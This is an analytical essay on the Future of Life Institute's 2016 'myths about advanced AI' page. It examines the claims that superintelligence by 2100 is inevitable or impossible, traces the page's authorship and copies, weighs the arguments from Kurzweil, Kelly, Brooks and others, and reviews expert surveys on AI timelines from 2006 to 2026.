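# The Future of Life Institute's two timeline myths: superintelligence by 2100 as inevitable or impossible

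## What the page says, who wrote it and how it spread

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is a short web article about common misunderstandings of artificial intelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in August 2016. An accompanying illustrated chart pairs each myth with a brief "fact". The myths at the top of the chart are that superintelligence (general intelligence far beyond the human level) by 2100 is inevitable and that it is impossible. FLI answers both with the same fact, that superintelligence "may happen in decades, centuries or never", because AI experts disagree.

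FLI is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and FLI's president, founded it in the spring of 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Tegmark's popular book on the future of AI, *Life 3.0* (2017), describes a first meeting of about thirty people at his house that March. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but thought the group's first major goal should be to bring AI-safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, into the mainstream. In January 2015 FLI brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico, and more than eight thousand people later signed the open letter that came out of it. The myths page is part of the same campaign. Its stated aim is to clear away "boring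 pseudo-controversies" so that people can argue about the questions on which experts really differ.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to equal or surpass people at every kind of mental work. He uses "human-level AI" and "strong AI" as synonyms for AGI, and places superintelligence far beyond it. The myths page has no such list of definitions. There Tegmark writes of "superhuman AI" and asks when machines will greatly exceed human-level intelligence, but he answers with polls about when human-level AI will arrive. Those dates can apply to superintelligence only if the step between the two is very short. FLI gives a different definition of AGI in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the longer introductory page that now contains the whole article. It says AGI would "outperform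 humans at nearly every cognitive task", so matching people would not be enough, but AGI would not have to surpass them at every task.

### The timeline myths in the article and on the graphic

Tegmark starts the timeline part of the myths page with the general misconception that we know with great certainty how long superhuman AI will take. He answers the popular myth that "we know we'll get superhuman AI this century" with examples of unfulfilled technological promises, some of them made by the founders of AI. The counter-myth is that "we know we won't get superhuman AI this century", and he disputes it by citing the poor record of eminent scientists who declared a technology out of reach. He mentions physical impossibility only as the most extreme form of the counter-myth. He concludes from opinion polls of AI researchers that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know."

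Tegmark also describes a related myth, that people who worry about AI think it is "only a few years away". He replies that most people on record with such worries guess that superhuman AI is at least decades away. They argue that as long as nobody can be 100% sure that superhuman AI won't come this century, it makes sense to start safety research now rather than "the night before some programmers drinking Red Bull decide to switch ...", since many of the safety problems may take decades to solve.

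The graphic is blunter. "By 2100" replaces "this century", which changes nothing of substance, but "inevitable" and "impossible" replace "we know we'll get" and "we know we won't get", and that does change something. Both myths in the article are about how sure a person is entitled to be. Somebody who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 95% believes neither of them, and nor does somebody who puts it at 2%. The words on the graphic can bear the same meaning, but they also suggest something about the world. "Impossible" hints at a barrier in nature. "Inevitable" hints that no law, war or change of mind could keep people from building the thing. A reader who saw only the chart might take FLI to be arguing against technological fate, whereas Tegmark's paragraphs warn only against overconfidence. (The stronger reading suits FLI's later position rather well, since a campaign to prohibit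 superintelligence makes little sense if its arrival is inevitable.)

The entry on "years away" changes further. When Tegmark lists the chart's misconceptions at the end of his first chapter, he shortens this one to "it's just years away", leaving out the worried people and their opinions. It appears alongside the ideas that the concern is about AI turning evil or conscious. In the article, the myth is about what a group of people believe, which anyone in 2016 could have tested by reading what they had published. "Just years away" is a forecast, and calling it a myth implies some knowledge of the date, which fits poorly with "we simply don't know". The formula "decades, centuries or never" also leaves out the possibility of arrival within a few years.

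### Authorship and dating

According to the *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter*, Tegmark created the feature as part of his talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. More than a thousand people attended that year's meeting in Berkeley, California. FLI's website dates the newsletter 14 October 2016, but the newsletter's text places the conference "this month", so the talk and the feature date from August.

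The article has no byline, but the prose points to a single author. The otherwise impersonal text includes the sentence "I sympathize with Rodney Brooks", about a robotics pioneer whom Tegmark knew. A parallel passage in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* also suggests that he wrote the article. Where the website has "many AI researchers roll their eyes" at a headline about Stephen Hawking and killer robots, Tegmark writes in the book that he rolled his own.

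The longer page is harder to date because FLI put no date on it. It cannot be older than January 2015, since it reports guesses by researchers at the Puerto Rico conference. It may well be older than the myths page, because it treats the warnings of Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates as recent news that needs explaining. A blogger who copied *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018 also copied the heading and opening paragraph of the myths article, so FLI must have added the article to the longer page in the eighteen months after August 2016.

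FLI also kept editing the page after that August. The reading list below the article includes talks from a 2017 conference and *Life 3.0*. Somebody corrected "great certainly" to "great certainty" in the longer version but not in the separate article. Both web versions still give 2045 as the median answer in the Puerto Rico poll, although *Life 3.0*, which FLI recommends in the reading list, gives 2055.

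### Earlier lists of myths

Neither myth was new in 2016. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of Silicon Valley, had already described a rich and influential technical subculture that believed "we're inevitably making computers that will be smarter and better than us", and he called this belief a mythology.

A month later, in December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser reached a conclusion close to FLI's by a different argument in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, written for the World Economic Forum. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Muehlhauser began with a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines able to do most human professions to arrive this century, with superintelligence following within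 a few decades. He doubted that their agreement deserved much trust, because AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-range forecasting, and their past predictions had a mixed record. He wrote that extrapolating from trends usually beats expert opinion, but the best trends available concerned computer hardware, and the timing also depended on breakthroughs in algorithms, which nobody could predict. He concluded that readers should be equally sceptical of confident claims that such machines were coming soon and confident claims that they were very far away.

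Tegmark infers ignorance from disagreement among experts. Muehlhauser's argument is stronger because it would hold even if they all agreed. Muehlhauser also supplied good evidence for FLI's later entry on "years away". He and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, two of the people most associated with worry about AI, both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to.

The closest precursor to the myths page is Russell and Tegmark (2015), *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, published on FLI's website on Christmas Eve. Earlier that year the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, had published a report that attributed concern about AI to "Luddite-induced paranoia". Its president, Robert Atkinson, held that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off" and that this should not even be debatable. Tegmark and Stuart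 Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that recent surveys of AI researchers showed arrival estimates "ranging from never to not very far off". They added that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so it was prudent to begin work on them.

The December 2015 text already contains much of the myths page, including the range of expert guesses, the argument from prudence, and the complaint about the word "Luddite", which became a separate entry on the graphic. The near end of the range changed from "not very far off" to "decades" on the chart eight months later.

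By then the myth list had become a common way of arguing about AI, and writers used it to support opposing views. Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong* appeared in March 2016, during the match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The first myth it lists is "We will never create AI with human-like intelligence." Gizmodo replies that brains are machines which obey the laws of physics, and that it is "only a matter of time" before computers excel at nearly any human activity, whether that takes a couple of decades or centuries. This rejects FLI's myth that superintelligence is impossible but comes close to its myth that superintelligence is inevitable, though without the 2100 deadline.

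Atkinson's side published its own list in June 2016, ITIF's *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared AI systems to shovels and tractors, tools in the service of people. In July Atkinson condensed it for a general audience in HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*. The last myth is that smart machines will take over and perhaps exterminate humanity. He countered that progress in chips was slowing, that AI outside deep learning was advancing only modestly, and that even major advances were "highly unlikely" to yield a machine with humanity's intellectual capacity. FLI's list followed within weeks, but it does not mention Atkinson, and the newsletter ties it to the Berkeley talk, so there is no good reason to call it a rejoinder. It would have been an imperfect one anyway, because "highly unlikely" is not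 "impossible", and the myth as FLI worded it does not cover Atkinson's position or that of most serious sceptics.

### Copies, adaptations and translations

The most substantial copy is in the first chapter of Tegmark's own book, *Life 3.0*, which repeats the article almost word for word. The chapter replaces "superhuman AI" with "superhuman AGI", uses the later poll figure, and includes a chart of the common myths.

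In the book, the passage follows a survey in which Tegmark divides thinkers about AI into three schools. Digital utopians expect superhuman AI, probably this century, and welcome it. Members of the beneficial-AI movement, his own camp, also think it likely this century but believe that a good outcome will take work. Techno-skeptics think it is so hard to build that it won't happen for hundreds of years. All three, he writes, "need to be taken seriously", because each includes world-leading experts. Yet a few pages later he calls it a misconception that we know superhuman AI won't come this century. The two passages are compatible only if the techno-skeptics are less than certain of their view, and Tegmark's own anecdote shows that at least one of them, Brooks, was certain. In December 2014 Brooks told him that he was 100% sure it wouldn't happen in Tegmark's lifetime. Tegmark asked by email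 whether he didn't mean 99%. "No wimpy 99%," Brooks answered. "100%." This is still a weaker claim than that superintelligence by 2100 is impossible, since Tegmark, born in 1967, is unlikely to live until then.

A second version appeared on MinutePhysics, a YouTube channel that explains physics in short animations. FLI sponsored the video, in which Tegmark presented what he had taken from a 2017 AI conference he helped to organise at Asilomar, California. A transcript on VoiceTube, a site for learners of English, shows that the video leaves out the two claims about 2100. When the host asks when exactly superintelligence will arrive, Tegmark answers that most AI researchers think it is "at least decades away", and that the research needed to keep it beneficial might take decades too. In the article, he had attributed the first view to people who worry about AI, rather than to AI researchers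 in general. The video also omits "centuries or never" and the graphic's admission that the answer is unknown, so viewers are given only a lower bound.

That video probably reached far more people than most web articles do. Net Literacy, an American nonprofit that collects teaching material, reported about 900,000 views when it recommended the video in March 2019. FLI's longer page also links to versions in Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian. The views and foreign-language versions show that the material was seen and copied, but not what anyone came to believe about superintelligence. The view count may also include people who left after ten seconds.

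The smaller copies are inconsistent in what they keep. The blogger of February 2018 reproduced FLI's promise to clear up the most common myths, but none of the myths themselves. Another blog post, *Myths About the Risks of AI*, keeps the central point that "experts disagree on the timeline" and uses the term "superhuman AGI", which is the book's wording, not the website's. Its writer also kept the Red Bull joke but changed its point. Tegmark had used the programmers to argue for starting safety research early, while in the blog post just one of them could switch on human-level AGI at any time.

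## The case for each rejected claim, and the page's replies

Tegmark calls both timeline myths popular but names nobody who held them. Surprisingly few people who wrote seriously about AI believed either claim exactly as stated. Several sounded certain in one sentence and hedged in another.

### Who thought superintelligence was inevitable?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who became a director of engineering at Google, is the obvious candidate for someone who thinks superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable. The AI Myths web page *Superintelligence is coming soon*, which treats its title as a misconception, singles out two of his predictions. He expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and a "Singularity" by 2045, when people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Both dates fall decades before 2100. The roboticist Hans Moravec belongs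 to the same tradition, and Tegmark credits Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) with inspiring a generation of digital utopians. But Tegmark also reports that most of these utopians think human-level AGI "might" happen within twenty to a hundred years. Counted from 2017, the far end of that hedged forecast falls after 2100.

Better evidence for the myth seems to come from Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *WIRED*. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) wrote that nine leading experts on a conference panel had "all agreed this superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away". He doesn't name the conference, but it was evidently FLI's own meeting at Asilomar. The meeting's programme, published in Conn's (2017) *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists a panel of nine on 7 January 2017, in a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" The panel included Kurzweil, Elon Musk, Nick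 Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Sam Harris and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and according to Big Think, FLI's president, Tegmark, led the discussion. By Kelly's account, then, all nine panellists endorsed a claim that FLI had listed as a myth five months before the meeting.

Other accounts of the panel are less dramatic. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think…* reports that the panellists first agreed that superintelligence was possible. They then answered "Will it actually happen?" with a choice of "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". Nearly all said yes, Musk joked, and Bostrom said "probably". Harris added that only some catastrophe could prevent it. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us all* (2017) reports that everyone, including Bostrom, said yes, while Big Think reports that only "most" of the panel agreed.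 None of these reports mentions a question about 2100.

"Not far away" has even less support. According to Marketing AI Institute, the timing question was how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI, and the answers ranged from days to years. Those answers are easy to mistake for forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* says the whole panel agreed that superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away". Kelly may have made the same mistake.

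### The argument for inevitability

The argument behind those yeses is better than the myth. Its first premise is that intelligence is something physical systems do, and no known law caps it at the human level. Its second is that people have strong incentives to build superintelligence. Bostrom told the Asilomar audience that the speed of AI progress is hard to change because "there are big forces pushing on it", and that the advantage of getting to superintelligence first is so large that he could hardly see how the race might go slowly. The argument concludes that if superintelligence is possible and powerful people keep wanting it, they will build it unless something stops them.

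In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, people would not have to work out how to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, because the machines would do it themselves.

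All of this supports a conditional conclusion. Harris made an exception for catastrophe, and Musk put the alternatives starkly: "We are heading to superintelligence or civilization is destroyed." Anyone who wants to drop the condition and say "certainly by 2100" has to rule out every event that could halt the work for long enough, over more than eighty years. FLI could hardly do that, having been set up by people who also worried about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. (Whether people might simply decide not to build it is a further question, which FLI took up later.)

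The conditional conclusion also doesn't contain a date. Suppose each year of continued work has the same chance of success. At 5% a year, the chance of success between 2016 and 2100 is about 99%. At 1% it is 57%, and at 0.1% it is 8%. Success is certain in the long run in all three cases, so someone can accept the whole argument and still think superintelligence unlikely this century. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, makes this distinction when it says machine intelligence is "almost certain" to surpass ours eventually, and "quite possibly within our lifetimes".

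Kurzweil tried to derive a date from exponential growth. Kelly objected that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and that he could find no evidence of the same growth in intelligence. Kurzweil replied that intelligence rises by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential growth in resources adds levels at a steady pace. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion, which is fair, but a steady pace is enough for a forecast if one knows how many levels remain. If the industry climbed one level a decade from 2017, a superintelligence six levels up would arrive in the 2070s and one twelve levels up in the 2130s. Kurzweil said that "we are not that many levels away" from what the neocortex can do. His date depends on that judgement, and exponential growth is not evidence for it.

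### Who thought it was impossible?

"Impossible" can mean that superintelligence would violate the laws of nature, that the idea is too confused to describe anything that could exist, or that it is too far off to arrive by 2100. People who dismissed superintelligence often switched between these meanings, though evidence about one is mostly irrelevant to the others.

Few people argue that superintelligence is physically impossible. Kelly comes closest when he says that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity has a limit, and asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. He also attacks the common assumption that a computer can run any kind of thinking a brain can. In theory all computation is equivalent, but the theory allows unlimited memory and time, so a real computer might run the same thinking too slowly to be useful. He concludes that very human-like thought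 will need very human-like tissue. That would be a barrier to copying people in silicon, but it wouldn't prevent other kinds of silicon minds from outdoing us, and Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many respects.

Kelly's main argument is that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. AI Myths makes the same point with the calculator, and adds that by a loose enough definition a dog that sniffs out drug smugglers is superintelligent. Kelly expects hundreds of new species of mind, each very good at some things and poor at others.

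This is a good objection to ranking intelligence on a single scale, but it weakens the case for superintelligence less than Kelly supposes. A machine that did better than people on every dimension would be smarter than them however the dimensions were weighted, so no single scale is necessary. Kelly replies that engineering always involves trade-offs. He argues that no single machine beats an average person at everything physical, and that no mind will do everything well. But trade-offs apply within limits on resources, and a data centre doesn't have to run on food or fit inside a skull, as a brain does. Bart Selman, a computer scientist on the Asilomar panel, accepted that machines would pass people in some areas before others, "an uneven process", and still answered yes.

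AI Myths relies on François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher who argues that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, culture and set of problems. He writes that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. Otherwise, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the world's major problems, and they aren't. This seems weak evidence about machines, since a genius's brain is nearly the same size as an average person's and runs at the same speed. Chollet is more persuasive when he argues that better brains were never the main bottleneck in designing AI, and that other obstacles increasingly slow progress. Kelly similarly argues that experiments limit the pace of discovery, because cells grow at their own speed and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything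 new. If both are right, superintelligence may come long after human-level AI.

Most of the famous dismissals of superintelligence rest on the view that it is merely too far off. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", a comparison that makes sense only if Mars could one day be overpopulated. The Future of Life Institute also reads Ng as having longer timelines and therefore giving priority to nearer problems. In Fortune's *Forget the naysayers: robots pose no threat to humanity, these experts say* (2015), Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Palm Computing, said "There won't be an intelligence explosion", but two sentences later he limited this to "the coming decades".

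Rodney Brooks comes nearest to holding the rejected claim that superintelligence by 2100 is impossible. He told Tegmark he was 100% sure it wouldn't happen, but only within Tegmark's lifetime. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he said machines as intelligent as people would take "well over 100 years" and "maybe many hundred", which puts them after 2100. But Brooks had rewritten the magazine's question to ask for machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". FLI's definition doesn't include consciousness, so he was forecasting something harder to build and perhaps impossible to verify. His own essay on the future of AI mostly gives reasons to distrust the other side, which aren't enough to justify 100% certainty. He argues that belief in a dated singularity resembles religion, and that plentiful computing power doesn't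 mean anyone is close to a program that can do AI research.

The other critics don't claim certainty. Kelly grants at the end of his essay that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "highly unlikely, but it is greater than zero". AI Myths admits that speculation about superintelligence "cannot be definitively refuted", though it weakens this concession by bringing up alien overlords. The claim it targets, that superintelligence is coming *soon*, is close to one that FLI also listed as a myth.

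### Failed promises

Tegmark answers the claim that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable by pointing to fusion power plants and flying cars. These examples show that people have promised technologies too early, but not that a technology won't arrive by a date eighty years away. An optimist could respond with examples of promises that engineers kept.

His main example from AI is the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. It is a poor example because the proposal did not promise a machine with human intelligence, let alone a superhuman one. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their two co-authors wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in "one or more" of these problems over a summer. AI Myths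 misreads the proposal more badly than Tegmark does, and says the proposers assumed they could simulate every feature of intelligence in one summer. Whether the workshop produced even one significant advance is debatable. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did bring a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had begun it before the workshop.

The page could have used stronger examples. For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced old AI forecasts to their original sources. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

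Muehlhauser also found that later accounts exaggerate the hype. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Writers still cite the line, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the same article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". Nor was human-level AI "repeatedly" over-hyped. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. After about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and in 1977 McCarthy, the first name on the Dartmouth proposal, said it would take "five to 500 years", which is close to the answer FLI gave four decades later.

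### Failed denials

Tegmark's examples on the other side are more famous, and their history is more awkward than he lets on. Ernest Rutherford spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and *The Times* reported the next morning that he had said anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, later recalled reading about the speech, being irritated by it, and thinking of the nuclear chain reaction while he waited at a traffic light. If Szilard remembered correctly, Tegmark's "less than 24 hours" is about right, but Rutherford's remark helped to provoke the idea. It was also only an idea, since Szilard didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and the first reactor didn't run until December 1942.

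Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms one at a time, and he was right that this would never produce more energy than it used. But he mistakenly treated the known method as the only one. A sceptic who argues that current AI techniques can't produce superintelligence could be making the same mistake, so the example is relevant to Brooks's 100% certainty.

Richard Woolley's dismissal of interplanetary travel as "utter bilge" is a less useful example. He said it in January 1956, on arriving in Britain to become Astronomer Royal, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik the following year. But as *Time* reported it, much of his complaint was about budgets. He predicted that nobody would pay for such travel and said the money would be better spent on telescopes. People have since walked on the Moon, but nobody has yet travelled to another planet, so Woolley hasn't been proved wrong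 if "interplanetary travel" means people travelling between planets.

Two anecdotes can't establish the "dismal track record" that Tegmark attributes to techno-sceptics, because people remember such denials when they turn out to be wrong. In AI, the sceptics of the 1960s who doubted Simon's ten-year forecast or Good's predicted date of 1978 were right. Sceptics did worse with tasks such as chess and Go, which some people had thought beyond machines. The anecdotes do make complete certainty that something is impossible look reckless. Tegmark needs little more than that, since he argues only that nobody can be very confident that the probability is zero.

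### The argument from physics

Tegmark has a different reply to the most extreme sceptic. He argues that a brain is an arrangement of quarks and electrons that acts as a powerful computer, and that no law of physics prevents people from building "even more intelligent quark blobs". The point about brains is a strong existence proof, because matter has already produced human intelligence. Kelly's doubts about silicon don't weaken it, since living tissue is also made of quarks.

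The second half goes beyond the proof. The existence of brains doesn't show that anything better can exist, so Kelly is right to ask whether we are already at the limit. His own list of possible minds contains a plausible answer. It opens with a mind like ours that is "just faster in answering", which he calls the easiest to imagine. We are below the limit unless human neurons happen to work at the greatest speed that physics allows, which is extremely unlikely.

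The argument shows only that intelligence greater than ours is physically possible. Physics permits many things that nobody will build by 2100, so Brooks could accept the whole argument about quarks and keep his estimate of several hundred years. The argument also doesn't address the complaint that superintelligence is ill-defined, and the myths article has no other reply to that complaint. This omission matters for Tegmark's own evidence, because researchers who picture different machines can give different dates without disagreeing about the pace of progress.

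## Do expert surveys support "we simply don't know"?

Tegmark's evidence for "we simply don't know" is that AI researchers give very different dates for human-level AI. He mentions "a number of surveys" but cites only one, a poll of the AI researchers at FLI's own Puerto Rico conference.

### The Puerto Rico poll

The median answer was 2045 according to the Future of Life Institute's website but 2055 according to *Life 3.0*. The institute's longer introductory page reports that most of the researchers guessed a date before 2060, which is consistent with either median.

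The original poll answers would settle the matter, but FLI doesn't seem to have published them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the participants and the programme, including a Sunday morning session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", but it doesn't give the poll question, the number of respondents or the results. The organisers had promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, which might explain why individual answers stayed private, but not why the wording of the question did. The poll is also missing from *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of twelve surveys compiled by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, although Katja Grace, who leads the group's own surveys, was at the conference.

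FLI named about eighty people in its group photograph, including economists, lawyers and philosophers, so probably a few dozen AI researchers answered. FLI had also chosen the guests. This makes the median a poor number to quote, but it doesn't weaken Tegmark's argument much, because he needs only a wide spread of answers, and some of the researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

People still quote the conference poll, sometimes incorrectly. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, says Tegmark thinks superintelligence "likely won't be developed until 2055". A few paragraphs later, it gives 2055 as the year by which the average expert at the conference was 50% certain of AGI. Shortform thus attributes the experts' estimate to Tegmark and turns a date with even odds of human-level AI into the earliest likely date for superintelligence.

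### What other surveys found

Tegmark had better evidence available. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom put questions to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They approached participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and in two on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living AI authors. Respondents were asked by what year a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The medians for all groups combined were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

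Those medians don't show how widely the answers varied or who gave them. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because some people named very distant years (the form accepted anything up to 5000). The medians also exclude everyone who ticked "never", which seven people did at the 50% level and 28, or 16.5%, at the 90% level. Some of those 28 may still have expected the machine to exist, since anyone who thought it only 80% likely in the long run would have had to tick "never" at the 90% level. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from the general-intelligence conferences, whose participants wanted the field to return to that goal. The most-cited authors gave 2050 for a 50% chance, compared with 2040 for the whole group. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called a biased questionnaire.

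Tegmark writes that all the surveys have the same conclusion, that the experts disagree. Müller and Bostrom concluded from theirs that the experts think "superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades". (In August 2025 Müller and Bostrom posted the paper on a preprint server, so a reader may now find these old answers under a recent date.)

Results also depended heavily on who was asked. At Dartmouth's 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results, in which 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In 2011, nearly half of the 60 people polled at a conference on general intelligence expected it before 2030, and almost 90% before 2100, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, a web chronology of such forecasts.

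In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled 193 prominent researchers, all fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about superintelligence itself, and 80 replied. According to the *Timeline of AI timelines*, nobody expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". Those twenty "never" votes are the best direct evidence for the "never" in FLI's "decades, centuries or never". The poll is much less useful for judging the 2100 deadline, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500.

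Etzioni published the poll in *MIT Technology Review* that September, a month after the myths page appeared, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The headline's claim doesn't follow from the poll, since a technology can be forty years away and still be dangerous. In November the magazine printed a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Dafoe and Russell (2016). Russell had written with Tegmark a year earlier to defend the debate, and Allan Dafoe was working on a larger survey.

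That survey closed in June 2016, and its results appeared the following year in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. They were asked about a more demanding milestone than Müller and Bostrom had used, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45, or about 2061. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The plain median answer to the question most like those in earlier surveys was 2057.

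Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. Grace (2017) reported in *Some survey results!* that more than half of the respondents nevertheless guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. Many of them therefore underestimated the disagreement that Tegmark had recognized.

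In early 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put a similar question to experts and to readers of a news article about AI. The *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that the median date for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2109 among AI experts, 2118 among roboticists and 2060 among the readers. The readers were much closer than the experts to thinking human-level AI inevitable this century.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the 2016 questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The date for even odds moved only from 2061 to 2060 in the six years to 2022, but fourteen months later, after the launch of ChatGPT, it was 2047. The team also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but those from the original two conferences gave very similar answers, so the wider pool doesn't explain the jump. Respondents still disagreed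 widely. Some expected such machines within a few years and others in hundreds, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes. Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in 2025, still described the results as "coming soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, FLI's own deadline. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and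 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the rough overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. It reaches 60% by 2065. The panellists were also predicting what other panellists would say, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. The institute reworded an earlier report after readers objected that it treated such answers as ordinary probabilities, according to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

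Newer reports don't replace these figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that is a view about policy. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some individual experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year.

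### How the wording moves the date

In 2016 Grace's team asked some respondents, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should almost coincide. But the date for even odds was 122 years away for occupations and 45 for tasks. The gap persisted in 2022 (2164 against 2060) and 2023 (2116 against 2047). Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which wording that shouldn't matter changes the answer. In the most extreme case Grace gives, the median chance of machines doing all tasks within twenty years was 10% in one group, while the median chance for all occupations was 0.01% in another.

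Nobody knows the cause. Before answering, people given the occupations question had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then about a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only people given the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. In the 2024 preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that some respondents may have pictured employers replacing their workers, although the question was only whether machines could do the work.

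Answers even depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2016, when respondents were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks, the median answer was in 40 years. When respondents were asked for the chance in 40 years, the median answer was 30%. In 2023, answers to the first kind of question implied a 50% chance in 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years.

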